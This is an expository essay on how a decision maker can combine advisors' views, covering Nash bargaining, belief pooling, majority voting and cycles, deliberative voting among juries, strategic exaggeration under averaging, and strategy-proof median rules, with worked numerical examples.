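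A robot can't carry out this agreement if it sees the cake and then maximises a sum of their payoffs with fixed weights. With equal weights, it would always split the cake, because splitting it scores 20 and giving one person the whole cake scores 15. The robot has to shift its weights towards whoever made the better prediction. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27.

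Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal plan works this way when people start with different beliefs. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case where everyone starts with the same beliefs.

However, two people's agreement to a bet is weak evidence that the bet is a good idea. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour, and whatever the colour is, their total payoff falls from 40 to 30. Philippe Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity, because people accept the same plan for incompatible reasons. The rule for choosing treatments also works as a bet, but it is easier to defend because it raises the average payoff in both states, so its value doesn't depend on whose belief is right.

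Both kinds of agreement need enforcement, because whoever loses the bet will want to renegotiate once the evidence is in. Some journals and government agencies already require researchers to commit to an analysis plan before they see the data, and a panel of experts could similarly commit to a decision rule. Committing to a rule is harder when nobody can list the possible results in advance.

### When bargaining gives the plain average

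The experts may need to agree on a probability instead of an action. For example, a team of scientists may want a shared view before planning its next experiments. *Solving the epistemic bargaining problem* (Robert Williams, 2020) works out which probability the Nash rule would select.

Williams measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between a probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An expert whose own probability is *a* then expects a team probability of *x* to be more inaccurate than *a* by (*x* − *a*)². Let δ be the loss the expert attaches to having no team probability. The expert's gain from agreeing on *x* is δ − (*x* − *a*)², and the Nash rule chooses the *x* that maximises the product of the experts' gains.

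When two experts would both accept any probability between their own, they agree on the plain average if and only if they lose equally from failure. Otherwise they agree on a probability closer to the view of whoever has less to lose. Suppose one expert is certain that a claim is true and the other is certain that it is false. They agree on 50% if both have a δ of 1, but on about 37% if the second expert's δ falls to 0.5.

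Experts may not reach any agreement if they would lose little by failing to agree. Two experts with probabilities of 20% and 80% have no compromise that both would accept if δ is below 0.09 for both, because each would then prefer failure even to the midpoint of 50%.

With more than two experts, equal losses no longer guarantee the plain average. Williams considers two experts who assign a probability of 1 and a third who assigns 0, all with a δ of 1. Their average is 67%, but the Nash rule gives about 60%. With nine experts at 1 and one at 0, the average is 90% and the Nash rule gives about 78%. The lone dissenter has more influence than under a plain average because any expert can block an agreement and the dissenter has the smallest gain.

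Williams thinks the choice between bargaining and averaging depends on whether accuracy is comparable between people. If it is, the team can minimise the total squared distance from its members' probabilities, which gives the plain average. If it isn't, that total has no clear meaning, and the Nash rule has the advantage of not needing it.

### Whether experts with a common goal should bargain

Scale invariance is one of the main attractions of the Nash rule, but it matters much less when experts have the same goal. If two doctors both want to save as many patients as possible, a life saved is worth the same on both their scales. Weerahandi and Zidek themselves suggest pooling beliefs when preferences are this similar.

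Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo defend bargaining mainly as a realistic description of how groups decide. Regulators compare new drugs with existing ones, and a law stays in force until enough people agree to replace it, so the status quo matters in a way that pooling doesn't account for. They also argue that bargaining justifies the weights better. Statisticians who average models often choose weights that penalise complicated models, and these weights don't depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

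But a decision maker can take harm into account without letting the experts bargain. In the example with two treatments, a planner with a pooled belief requires odds above 2 because the harm is twice the benefit. Bargaining afterwards raises this threshold because of expert 2's prior belief and power to refuse. If the experts have that power, the decision maker may have to accept the higher threshold or get them to agree on a rule first. If they are only advisors, there is little reason to give them a veto.

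Another argument for the Nash rule applies to groups too large to consult in full. In *Elements of Multi-Bayesian Decision Theory*, Weerahandi and Zidek (1983) found that Nash's was the only group solution they considered that is also optimal when a sample of the group does the bargaining. This is more useful to a body that represents many people than to a decision maker with three experts.

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dose and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The second opinion should arguably make the first doctor more confident, but neither a linear pool nor the bargained probability in Williams's model can exceed 97%. If both doctors started at 50% and then saw independent evidence, their odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 would multiply to about 776 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If they had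 both read the same test result, the second opinion would add almost nothing.

The two probabilities are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those probabilities will give the same result in both. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, therefore propose combining the experts' evidence instead of their probabilities. To do this, a decision maker has to ask each doctor what they saw and check how much of it the other doctor also saw.

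## Majority voting, and what discussion does to it

Majority voting requires only each advisor's choice between two options at a time, not payoffs or probabilities. In the budget example, the winner is 60, B's ideal point. B and C both prefer 60 to any lower number, and A and B both prefer it to any higher one, so 60 wins every contest by at least two votes to one.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this is a general pattern. Voters have single-peaked preferences if the options can be ordered so that each voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, states the theorem that if all the voters have single-peaked preferences, the committee adopts the median proposal. Any move away from the median voter's favourite loses, because that voter and everyone on the opposite side form a majority against it.

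Majority voting can fail to produce a winner when this condition isn't met. Suppose C comes to believe that the programme is worthless unless it is almost fully funded, so C now prefers 90 to 20 and 20 to 60. A and C then prefer 20 to 60, A and B prefer 60 to 90, and B and C prefer 90 to 20. Each option loses to another, so none wins. This is called a voting cycle. Starr and Kravitz (2009) explain in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles.

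### What the vote ignores

The next table compares three rules when the disagreement payoffs are 50 for A and 0 for B and C. The average uses equal weights.

| Change | Average of the proposals | Nash rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 39.5 | 60 |
| C's ideal point rises from 90 to 100 | 60 | 42.1 | 60 |
| A's disagreement payoff falls to 0 | 56.7 | 60 | 60 |
| B's ideal point falls from 60 to 50 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 50 |
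| All three ideal points rise by 10 | 66.7 | 49.5 | 70 |

How extreme A and C are doesn't affect the result of the vote, as long as they stay on the same sides of B. Disagreement payoffs and how much anyone cares don't affect it either, so A would still have only one vote if it multiplied all its payoffs by ten.

Majority voting protects the decision maker from one advisor with extreme views, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on the advisor in the middle. When the ideal point of B, the middle advisor, falls by 10, the voting outcome also falls by 10, while the average falls by only 3.3. A bias that all the advisors share shifts the outcome by its full amount, as it does with averaging.

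The decision maker can still influence the result by choosing the advisors. Adding two with ideal points of 10 and 30 would lower the median from 60 to 30, while adding two with ideal points of 0 and 100 would leave it at 60.

The outcome also depends on which proposals are on the ballot. If B's proposal of 60 is left off and only 20 and 90 remain, B has the deciding vote and prefers 90, which is 30 points from its ideal, while 20 is 40 points away. The outcome then moves from 60 to 90.

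### Raising the threshold

Some committees require more than a simple majority to change anything. A number is stable if no other number could get enough votes to replace it. Only 60 is stable when two votes out of three are enough, but every Pareto-efficient number, from 20 to 90, is stable when all three are needed.

A panel of five has a threshold in between. Suppose the ideal points are 10, 20, 60, 80 and 90.

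| Votes needed for a change | Stable numbers |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 to 80 |
| 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 |

A higher threshold gives the starting point more influence. If last year's budget was 50, our three advisors would raise it to 60 by majority vote, but if the vote had to be unanimous, it would stay at 50, the same gridlock as in bargaining.

If the starting point is 0, all three advisors would accept any increase of less than 40, so requiring unanimity doesn't determine which one they adopt. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it would propose 20, while C would propose a number just below 40. The Nash rule yields 26.7 without giving any advisor the right to propose.

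### Decisions with more than one number

Majority voting is much less stable when the decision involves several numbers. Suppose three departments share a budget of 90, and each cares only about its own share. They start with an equal split and hold three votes.

| Vote | Current split (A, B, C) | Proposed split | Who votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 45, 45, 0 | A and B |
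| 2 | 45, 45, 0 | 80, 5, 5 | A and C |
| 3 | 80, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | B and C |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, yet at the end each department has 20 less than it started with and 60 is unspent. Everyone would now vote to return to the equal split, which would complete a cycle.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey considered voters who prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point. He showed that if every option loses to some other option, a series of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore reach almost any outcome, including one that is worse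 for everybody.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why an unbeaten option is so rare when there are two numbers to choose. On a map of the voters' ideal points, a median line has no more than half of the points on either side. With an odd number of voters, an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If three advisors' ideal points form a triangle, each side of the triangle is a median line, and no point lies on all three sides. An unbeaten option exists only if the three ideal points lie on one straight line, and then it is the middle one.

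But the person who orders the votes has less power in practice than McKelvey's theorem suggests. They need to know everyone's preferences, and the voters must choose the option they prefer in each vote without thinking ahead. The rules of procedure may also limit their power. Feld and colleagues point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the last vote, so the final outcome must beat it. In the example, 10 each would lose to 30 each by three votes to none. A could still do well by offering a split of 59, 31 and 0, which B would support.

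Voters who know the whole agenda in advance can also protect themselves. According to Feld and colleagues, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that such voters never end up with an option that the status quo "covers". Option A covers option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties with. The equal split covers the option of 10 each, so voters who look ahead would not be led from the equal split to that option.

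The position of the ideal points also matters. Feld and colleagues use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. For three advisors it is the circle that just fits inside their triangle, so it is small when their ideal points are nearly in line. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move the outcome away from the centre, and the further the proposals have to swing back and forth.

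Another remedy is to require a larger majority. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no option can win 64% of the votes against the average voter's favourite. But the conditions concern how voters' preferences are distributed, and a small panel can't meet them. With three advisors, reaching 64% takes two votes, which is the same simple majority that produced the cycle.

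### How voting rules differ without discussion

So far, the advisors have known what they want. When they also have private information, they may want to talk before they vote, and talking can make the choice of voting rule much less important. Gerardi and Yariv (2006) study this using juries in *Deliberative Voting*.

In one of their examples, four jurors must convict or acquit a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees a piece of evidence that points to the truth 75% of the time. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and jurors 3 and 4 if it is above 60%. If they pooled their evidence, the probability of guilt would be 10% with one piece pointing to guilt, 50% with two and 90% with three. So they would disagree only when exactly two pieces point to guilt.

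Suppose two votes are enough to convict and nobody talks. In one equilibrium, jurors 1, 2 and 3 each vote according to their own evidence and juror 4 always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts when at least two of the first three jurors have evidence of guilt.

To check that this is an equilibrium, we need only consider cases where a juror's vote changes the verdict. Juror 1's vote matters when jurors 2 and 3 have voted in opposite ways. Their evidence cancels out, so the probability of guilt is 75% or 25% depending on juror 1's own evidence, and juror 1 should follow it. The same applies to jurors 2 and 3. Juror 4's vote matters when exactly one of the other three has voted to convict. Even if juror 4 has evidence of guilt, only two of the four pieces of evidence then point to guilt, so its probability is 50%, below juror 4's threshold of 60%.

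Now suppose that a conviction needs three votes. For the jury to convict in the same cases as before, juror 4 would have to vote to convict every time. But juror 4's vote now matters when exactly two of the others have voted to convict. If juror 4's own evidence points to innocence, the probability of guilt is again 50%, so juror 4 would rather acquit. The new rule therefore can't produce the same verdicts as the old one.

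### How discussion makes the rules equivalent

Discussion removes this difference. Suppose the jurors first report their evidence to an impartial mediator. The mediator tells all four to convict if at least two of the first three report evidence of guilt, and to acquit otherwise.

If everyone else follows this advice, no single juror can change the verdict, even when it takes three votes to convict. Juror 4 has no reason to object either, because the probability of guilt is still about 64% when the mediator says to convict and juror 4's own evidence points to innocence. The first three jurors have good reason to tell the truth, because the mediator recommends the verdict that all four would want based on three pieces of evidence.

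Gerardi and Yariv prove the general version of this example. An outcome here specifies the probability of each verdict for every possible combination of private information.

1. Take any outcome that people can reach in equilibrium, after some kind of discussion, under some voting rule. A standard result called the revelation principle says that they could also reach it by honestly telling a mediator what they know and voting as the mediator recommends.
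2. Let the mediator work out which verdict those votes would have produced, and recommend that verdict to everybody.
3. Everyone is willing to follow the recommendation, because under any non-unanimous rule a single vote can't overturn it.
4. Everyone is still willing to be honest with the mediator, because each report affects the verdict exactly as it did before.

Since the last two steps work for every non-unanimous threshold, all of these thresholds have the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

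The jurors can also manage without a mediator. They announce their evidence in a single round of public discussion, then all vote for the verdict it implies. If the outcome calls for a lottery, two of them each name a random number between 0 and 1, and the group adds the numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the total. The result is random as long as one of the two chose at random, so neither can rig it alone.

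Under a unanimity rule, one juror can block a conviction, so each juror must want to convict when the mediator recommends it. This rules out some outcomes that a majority rule allows. For example, under a majority rule, it is an equilibrium for the four jurors to convict whatever the evidence, since no single vote would change the verdict. Under unanimity, a juror with evidence of innocence would put the probability of guilt at 25% and vote to acquit.

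### Veto-free rules

The proof also works for more than two options. Gerardi and Yariv call a rule veto-free if, for every option, some set of votes selects it and would still select it if any one person voted differently. Plurality voting, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count, which gives options points according to their rank, are all veto-free when there are at least four voters. Once people can talk, all veto-free rules have the same set of equilibrium outcomes, and any other rule has the same set or a smaller one.

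The middle-proposal rule with equal weights is veto-free. If all three advisors propose 40, the outcome is 40, and it stays at 40 if one of them changes their proposal.

The Nash rule is not veto-free when the decision maker relies on the advisors' reports of their own payoffs. Any advisor can claim that every option except the fallback would leave it worse off than disagreement. The rule must then select the fallback, whatever the others report, so a single advisor can block any other option by changing its report.

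A weighted average isn't veto-free either. No advisor can block a decision, but one advisor can move the result away from a number the other two agree on. If all three propose 40 and one switches to 100, the average rises above 40.

So if the advisors choose from a fixed list of options and can talk first, majority voting allows every equilibrium outcome that the Nash rule or an average would. The choice of rule then gives the decision maker less influence than it might seem. Gerardi and Yariv conclude that the designer's problem becomes getting people to play the right equilibrium.

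### Whether people would really vote that way

By the theorem, the rules allow the same outcomes, but people may still reach different ones under different rules. The theorem also relies on people voting for options they dislike because they expect everyone else to vote the same way.

In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, nine members of a twelve-person jury want to acquit, three want to convict, and nobody has any private information. According to the theorem, convicting is an equilibrium under every threshold from two to eleven, because if all twelve vote to convict, no single juror can change the verdict. But voting to convict never helps a juror who wants an acquittal, and it can hurt. If all jurors vote for the verdict they want, the jury convicts when the threshold is three or lower and acquits when it is four or higher.

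Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) raise the same objection in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*. They assume that people vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome. If four members of a group of seven prefer one option and three prefer the status quo, the first option wins when it needs four votes and loses when it needs five.

Gerardi and Yariv reply that the equivalence still holds if what the others know could always persuade each juror either way, and each juror's own information sometimes changes the verdict they want. Even jurors with very different standards of proof can meet these conditions. With twelve jurors whose evidence is right two thirds of the time, the probability of guilt a juror requires to convict can be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.9%. Courts also question potential jurors to remove people who could not judge the case on its evidence.

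This reply does not help with advisors who have fixed ideal points. Nothing A could learn would make it prefer 60 to 20, so the threshold still matters for A, B and C. The reply is more convincing for advisors who lean one way but would change their recommendation if the facts were different.

Another weakness is that the theorem covers only one person changing their vote at a time. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, describe landlords voting on a housing tax that they want only if it would raise rents. If they all vote for the tax regardless of the evidence, no landlord can change the result alone. But they would all be better off if each voted according to their own evidence, so a group that can coordinate would agree to do that instead.

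Deng and colleagues then add tenants, who want the opposite of what the landlords want. If the larger side makes up a large enough share of voters, majority voting leads to the decision that side would make if it knew the facts. If its share is below a critical level, no equilibrium is stable when groups of voters can change their votes together.

### Vetoes and honest discussion

Gerardi and Yariv ask which outcomes are possible, whether or not people reveal everything they know. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, instead study whether a voting rule encourages people to be honest, and find that unanimity is particularly bad at this.

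In one model, three jurors each have one piece of evidence. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a tough juror wants to convict if at least one does. The jurors don't know which type the others are. They report their evidence in a straw poll and then vote.

Under unanimity, a tough juror whose evidence points to innocence can gain by lying if the other two are honest. A false report of guilt can change the verdict only if both of the others have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious, and in that case the tough juror wants a conviction. If the straw poll shows that nobody else has evidence of guilt, the tough juror can veto a conviction by voting to acquit, so the lie carries no risk.

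Under majority rule, lying is risky. It helps if the other two are both cautious and have evidence of guilt. But if both are tough and have evidence of innocence, the lie leads them to convict a defendant whom all three would have acquitted, and the liar's own vote can't stop them. Let *q* be the probability that a juror is cautious and *p* the probability that a piece of evidence is right. The tough juror does best by being honest if

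((1 − *q*)/*q*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

A matching condition applies to a cautious juror who has evidence of guilt. If the evidence is right 75% of the time, both conditions hold when *q* is between about 40% and 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, the range widens to about 26% to 74%.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, completely honest discussion is possible only if the members would never disagree once they had shared their information. Any group that can be completely honest under unanimity can also be completely honest under every other threshold, but the reverse is not true. An advisor with a veto in bargaining may also be tempted to exaggerate the case for a change, since it can still refuse the result.

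Their earlier paper compares the two rules in a three-person committee whose members care partly about fairness and partly about their own interests. With discussion, there are equilibria under majority rule, but not under unanimity, in which the committee always decides as it would if all the information were public. Under unanimity, discussion can even lead the committee to reject an option that every member would have supported with full information, and that the committee would not have rejected without discussion.

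Honesty under majority rule depends on the jurors not knowing each other's biases. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that if biases differ and everyone knows them, jurors won't all be honest in a straw poll, whatever the voting threshold. A decision maker who asks advisors to declare their interests can correct for bias more easily, but if the declarations are public, the advisors may share less of what they know.

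### Evidence from experiments and large elections

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how much voting rules matter in practice. Members had the same interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with or without discussion first.

Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. With discussion, the differences were much smaller and the groups made better decisions under every rule. People generally shared their private information openly, even though some had reasons not to.

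The experiment therefore supports the idea that discussion makes voting rules more alike. Gerardi and Yariv's theorem shows only that groups could reach the same outcomes under different majority rules, whereas the groups in the experiment tended to do so, even when one of the rules was unanimity. But an earlier experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that people in a straw poll revealed less than theory predicted.

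The median can also remain important when people talk freely. *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2018) describes an experiment in which groups discussed how to respond to a gift and which lottery to choose. The median member's preference significantly affected the group's decision in both tasks.

Honest discussion may be harder to achieve in a large electorate. Odora (2025), in *Deliberation and Voting*, studies two-candidate elections in which voters' interests only sometimes conflict. Everyone prefers a candidate who is far more competent, but if the two are about equally competent, voters choose according to ideology. Voters aren't certain which case they are in. Odora proves that if the electorate is large enough, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to be truthful, whatever the voting rule. A panel of three advisors is far smaller, so honest discussion may still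 be possible there.

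## Advisors who tailor their reports to the rule

As the budget example showed, changing the weights in an average may have no effect once the advisors have adjusted their reports. How much advisors gain by adjusting depends on the rule.

### Exaggeration under averaging

Renault and Trannoy work out how far each advisor will go under a weighted average. Let *S* be the weighted total of everyone else's reports. An advisor with weight *w* and ideal point *b* gets exactly what it wants by reporting

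(*b* − *S*)/*w*.

If this number is below 0, the advisor's best report is 0, and if it is above 100, the best report is 100.

Suppose A, B and C have equal weights and start by reporting honestly. B's and C's reports contribute 50 to the average, which is already more than A wants, so A reports 0. Given A's and B's honest reports, C would have to report 190 to get an outcome of 90, so it reports the maximum, 100. B then needs to report 80 to bring the average to 60, its ideal point. A and C would like to move the average further, but they are already at the ends of the scale.

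In equilibrium, every advisor whose ideal point is above the outcome reports 100, and every advisor whose ideal point is below it reports 0. An advisor reports a number in between only if the outcome is its own ideal point. Renault and Trannoy use this to derive a formula for the outcome. They rank the advisors from the highest ideal point to the lowest and keep a running total of their weights, in per cent. With *n* advisors, the outcome is the median of the *n* ideal points and the first *n* − 1 running totals. For three advisors with equal weights and ideal points of 20, 60 and 90, the first two running totals are 33.3 and 66.7, so the outcome is the median of 20, 33.3, 60, 66.7 and 90, which is 60.

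| Weights (A, B, C) | Honest average | Reports after adaptation | Outcome after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 56.7 | 0, 80, 100 | 60 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 53 | 0, 100, 100 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 47.5 | 0, 100, 100 | 50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 31 | 0, 100, 100 | 20 |

Once the advisors have adapted, the outcome is 60, which is also the median proposal, for any weights that give A no more than 40% and C no more than 60%. Above 40%, each extra percentage point of weight for A lowers the outcome by one point, until the outcome reaches A's ideal.

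Exaggeration also hides how extreme an advisor is. If C's ideal point fell from 90 to 65, the average of honest reports would fall by 8.3, but C would still report 100 and the outcome would still be 60.

Exaggeration can also keep a shared bias from fully affecting the outcome. If all three ideal points rise by 10, the equilibrium outcome rises only from 60 to 66.7, because B and C both report the maximum of 100 while A still reports 0. A further rise of 10 in A's and B's ideal points would change nothing. However, the limits on reports would also restrict the rise in the outcome if the advisors had all learned that the programme deserved more money.

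### How much exaggeration can distort an average

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate the largest possible distortion in a large group. On a scale from 0 to 1, *y* is the equilibrium outcome and μ is the average of the true ideal points. Those who want more than *y* report 1 and the rest report 0, so *y* must equal the share of the weight held by those who report 1.

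This limits what μ can be. It is lowest if everyone in that share wants only slightly more than *y* and everyone else wants 0, which makes μ about *y*². It is highest if everyone in that share wants 1 and everyone else wants *y*, which makes μ equal to *y* + (1 − *y*)*y*. Rearranging these limits gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ *y* ≤ √μ.

If the true average is 50 on our scale, exaggeration can therefore move the outcome no lower than 29.3 and no higher than 70.7, whereas the median of the same group could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

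The comparison is less favourable when the true average is near one end of the scale. In one of their examples, 60% of the voters have ideal points spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the other 40% want exactly 40. The true average is 28 and the median is about 33, but the averaging rule gives 40. People who want a little more than the average can exaggerate a great deal because the top of the scale is far away, while those who want less have little room to exaggerate because they are already close to 0.

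Renault and Trannoy credit Marc Bilodeau with showing that, in this equilibrium, no group of voters could all do better by changing their reports together. This is not true of some of the voting equilibria in the previous section.

Some taxes work like a weighted average. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose which schools and courses receive it, so each firm's weight is its share of the tax. Firms typically give all of it to one institution, as the theory predicts. But according to Renault and Trannoy, Carla Marchese and Marcello Montefiori found no strong misreporting in a laboratory experiment, and the outcome fell between the honest average and the equilibrium.

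### Capping and trimming the reports

The decision maker can also change the range of permitted reports. Suppose they allow reports only from 0 to 60 and weight the advisors equally. A reports 0, B and C both report 60, and the outcome is 40. The cap moves the outcome by 20 points, and this effect remains after the advisors adapt because their exaggeration makes the cap bind.

Spain and Italy have a similar cap, since taxpayers there can assign only a small part of their income tax to the church. But a cap can prevent an outcome that everybody wants. If all three advisors had an ideal point of 90, the outcome would still be 60.

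*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) compares averages and medians when members have private information and each cares to some extent about what the others know. If the information is uniformly distributed and the planner chooses the permitted reports well, the average gives the members a higher total payoff than the median. This is true for any number of members, and in large groups it extends to many other distributions. An outside decision maker with an objective other than the members' total payoff may still prefer the median.

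Another common remedy is to discard the most extreme reports before averaging. Figure skating, for example, drops the highest and lowest scores. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that this does not remove the incentive to exaggerate unless the rule discards everything except the median. The rule may still count an advisor's extreme report, and in that case a more moderate report would have less effect on the average.

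In one of their examples, five people have ideal points of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85.

| Rule | Honest outcome | Outcome after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 39 | 40 |
| Average of the middle three | 35 | 33.3 |
| Median | 25 | 25 |

Once advisors have adapted their reports to the rule, trimming either moves the outcome towards the median person's ideal point or leaves it unchanged. It never brings the outcome closer to the middle of the scale. A decision maker who trims to moderate the outcome may therefore make it more extreme.

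Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students, who chose a number between 1 and 100 in groups of five. Under both the full and the trimmed average, most individual reports were at one end of the scale or the other. The outcomes were roughly a mixture of the theory's prediction (77% weight) and the result of honest reporting (23%). Trimming made people with extreme ideal points slightly more honest, but not enough to offset its other effect.

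Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, find that extreme exaggeration is inevitable under the mean. They note that many organisations know this and still use the mean, because it would give a better estimate if the reports were honest. That choice makes more sense when the advisors have little at stake.

### Why the median rewards honesty

Under the median, an advisor can't do better than report its own ideal point. When all three are honest, the outcome is 60. A wants less, but lowering its report from 20 to 0 leaves the median at 60. If A reported more than 60, the median would rise, which is worse for A. The same argument works for C in the other direction, and B already has the outcome it wants.

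This holds whatever the others report, because an advisor below the median can only move it up, and an advisor above it can only move it down. A rule under which honesty is always a best reply is called strategy-proof. The median is strategy-proof whenever preferences are single-peaked, even if an advisor minds a result 10 points too high much more than one 10 points too low.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified the other rules with this property. Renault and Trannoy state his theorem for rules that use only the ideal points, treat all *n* participants alike and always give an efficient outcome. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if its outcome is the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 fixed numbers.

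Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, give an argument that shows where the fixed numbers come from.

1. Suppose A's report is below the outcome under a strategy-proof rule. Lowering it further can't change the outcome. If the outcome fell, some advisor whose honest report was the original number would gain by lying. If it rose, an advisor who honestly wanted the lower number would gain by reporting the higher one.
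2. We can therefore replace every report below the outcome with 0, and every report above it with 100, without changing the result. What the rule does with these extreme reports determines what it does with all the others.
3. If the rule treats three advisors alike, only the number of advisors who report 100 matters. The rule then needs four settings, one each for zero, one, two and three such reports.
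4. Efficiency requires an outcome of 0 when nobody reports 100, and of 100 when everybody does. The two remaining settings are the fixed points.

### What the fixed points can do

The fixed points work like extra votes cast by the decision maker. The last column of the table shows what happens if A's ideal point is 50 and all three advisors therefore want more than the decision maker's 40.

| Fixed points | Outcome for 20, 60, 90 | Outcome for 50, 60, 90 |
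|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 (the plain median) | 60 | 60 |
| 33.3 and 66.7 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 and 100 | 90 | 90 |

Moving the fixed points can produce any outcome from 20 to 90, and the advisors have no reason to change their reports in response. In this respect the fixed points are more reliable than the weights in an average.

Two fixed points at 40 keep the outcome at 40 unless all the advisors want to move it in the same direction. Then it moves only as far as the ideal point nearest to 40. This is close to bargaining with a fallback of 40, but no advisor can gain by misstating what it wants. It also reduces the effect of a shared bias without removing it. To keep the outcome below 50 when every advisor wants at least 50, the decision maker would have to give up efficiency, for example by capping the outcome.

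Evenly spaced fixed points, such as 33.3 and 66.7 for three advisors, always give the same outcome as an equally weighted average does when advisors exaggerate. A decision maker who is content with that outcome can therefore get it with honest reports, and also learn what each advisor wants. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that if everyone wants either 0 or 100, the outcome is the percentage who want 100. For example, if two advisors want 0 and one wants 100, the proportional rule gives 33.3, while the plain median is 0.

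Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, find the rule in the same family that maximises the participants' total payoff. A decision maker with their own objective could adapt the idea, for instance by setting low fixed points for advisors known to lean high.

Strategy-proofness is harder to achieve when a decision involves several linked numbers. Suppose three advisors propose ways to divide 90 between schools, roads and parks: 60, 20 and 10; 20, 60 and 10; and 10, 20 and 60. The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which leaves 40 unspent. Averages always add up to 90, but the advisors can manipulate them. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, unless the links between the issues are very simple, no rule can resist manipulation while also accepting every consistent set of judgments, always returning a consistent result, treating the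 participants alike and treating different values even-handedly.

### Claims about disagreement payoffs

Under the Nash rule, an advisor gains by overstating its disagreement payoff if the decision maker believes it. Suppose the true disagreement payoffs are all 0. As before, if A reports 50, the outcome falls from 60 to about 39.5, and if A reports 80, it falls to 20, A's ideal point.

A's false claim of 80 doesn't hurt the decision maker if their best point is 40, which is equally far from 60 and 20. But if their best point were 75, the claim would cut their payoff from 85 to 45.

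If every advisor can make such claims, the rule no longer determines the outcome. Suppose A claims 80, which means it will accept nothing above 40, and C claims 50, which means it will accept nothing below 40. The only outcome left is 40. If A claimed more, no outcome would be acceptable and the fallback action would go ahead. If A claimed less, the outcome would rise. C is in the same position, so these claims form an equilibrium as long as nobody prefers the fallback to 40. Claims of 60 by A and 70 by C would likewise form an equilibrium at 60. Any efficient outcome that everyone prefers to the fallback can arise this way, depending on who manages to commit to a high claim.

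This is the main reason to set the disagreement payoffs without relying on the advisors' claims. The decision maker could, for example, base them on what each advisor received last year, or set them all to the same number and announce that no claim will change them.

### Misstated payoffs

Fixing the disagreement payoffs doesn't stop an advisor from shifting the outcome if it can misstate its other payoffs. Suppose A's disagreement payoff is fixed at 0, and A says that it loses two points, instead of one, for every unit of distance from 20. Its stated gain between 20 and 60 is then 140 − 2*x*, which is twice the 70 − *x* it would get by claiming a disagreement payoff of 50. Doubling a gain doesn't affect the Nash outcome, so the outcome is again 39.5. If A says that it loses five points per unit, the outcome is 20.

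A fixed fallback action keeps this lie from working. If the fallback is to spend nothing, A's disagreement payoff follows from the payoffs it reports, so claiming to lose points twice as fast only rescales A's payoffs, and the outcome stays at 26.7. But A can misstate its ideal point instead. The outcome with this fallback is four thirds of the lowest reported ideal point, so A can claim an ideal point of 15 and get exactly 20.

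An advisor can also pretend to be less risk-averse than it is. Suppose two parties divide a sum of money, and each one's payoff is its share raised to a power between 0 and 1, where a lower power means more risk aversion. If the powers are *a* and *b*, the Nash rule gives the first party a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each party therefore gains by claiming a power of 1, whatever the other claims. When both do so, they split the money equally, whatever their real attitudes to risk. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analysed this kind of misreporting in 1979.

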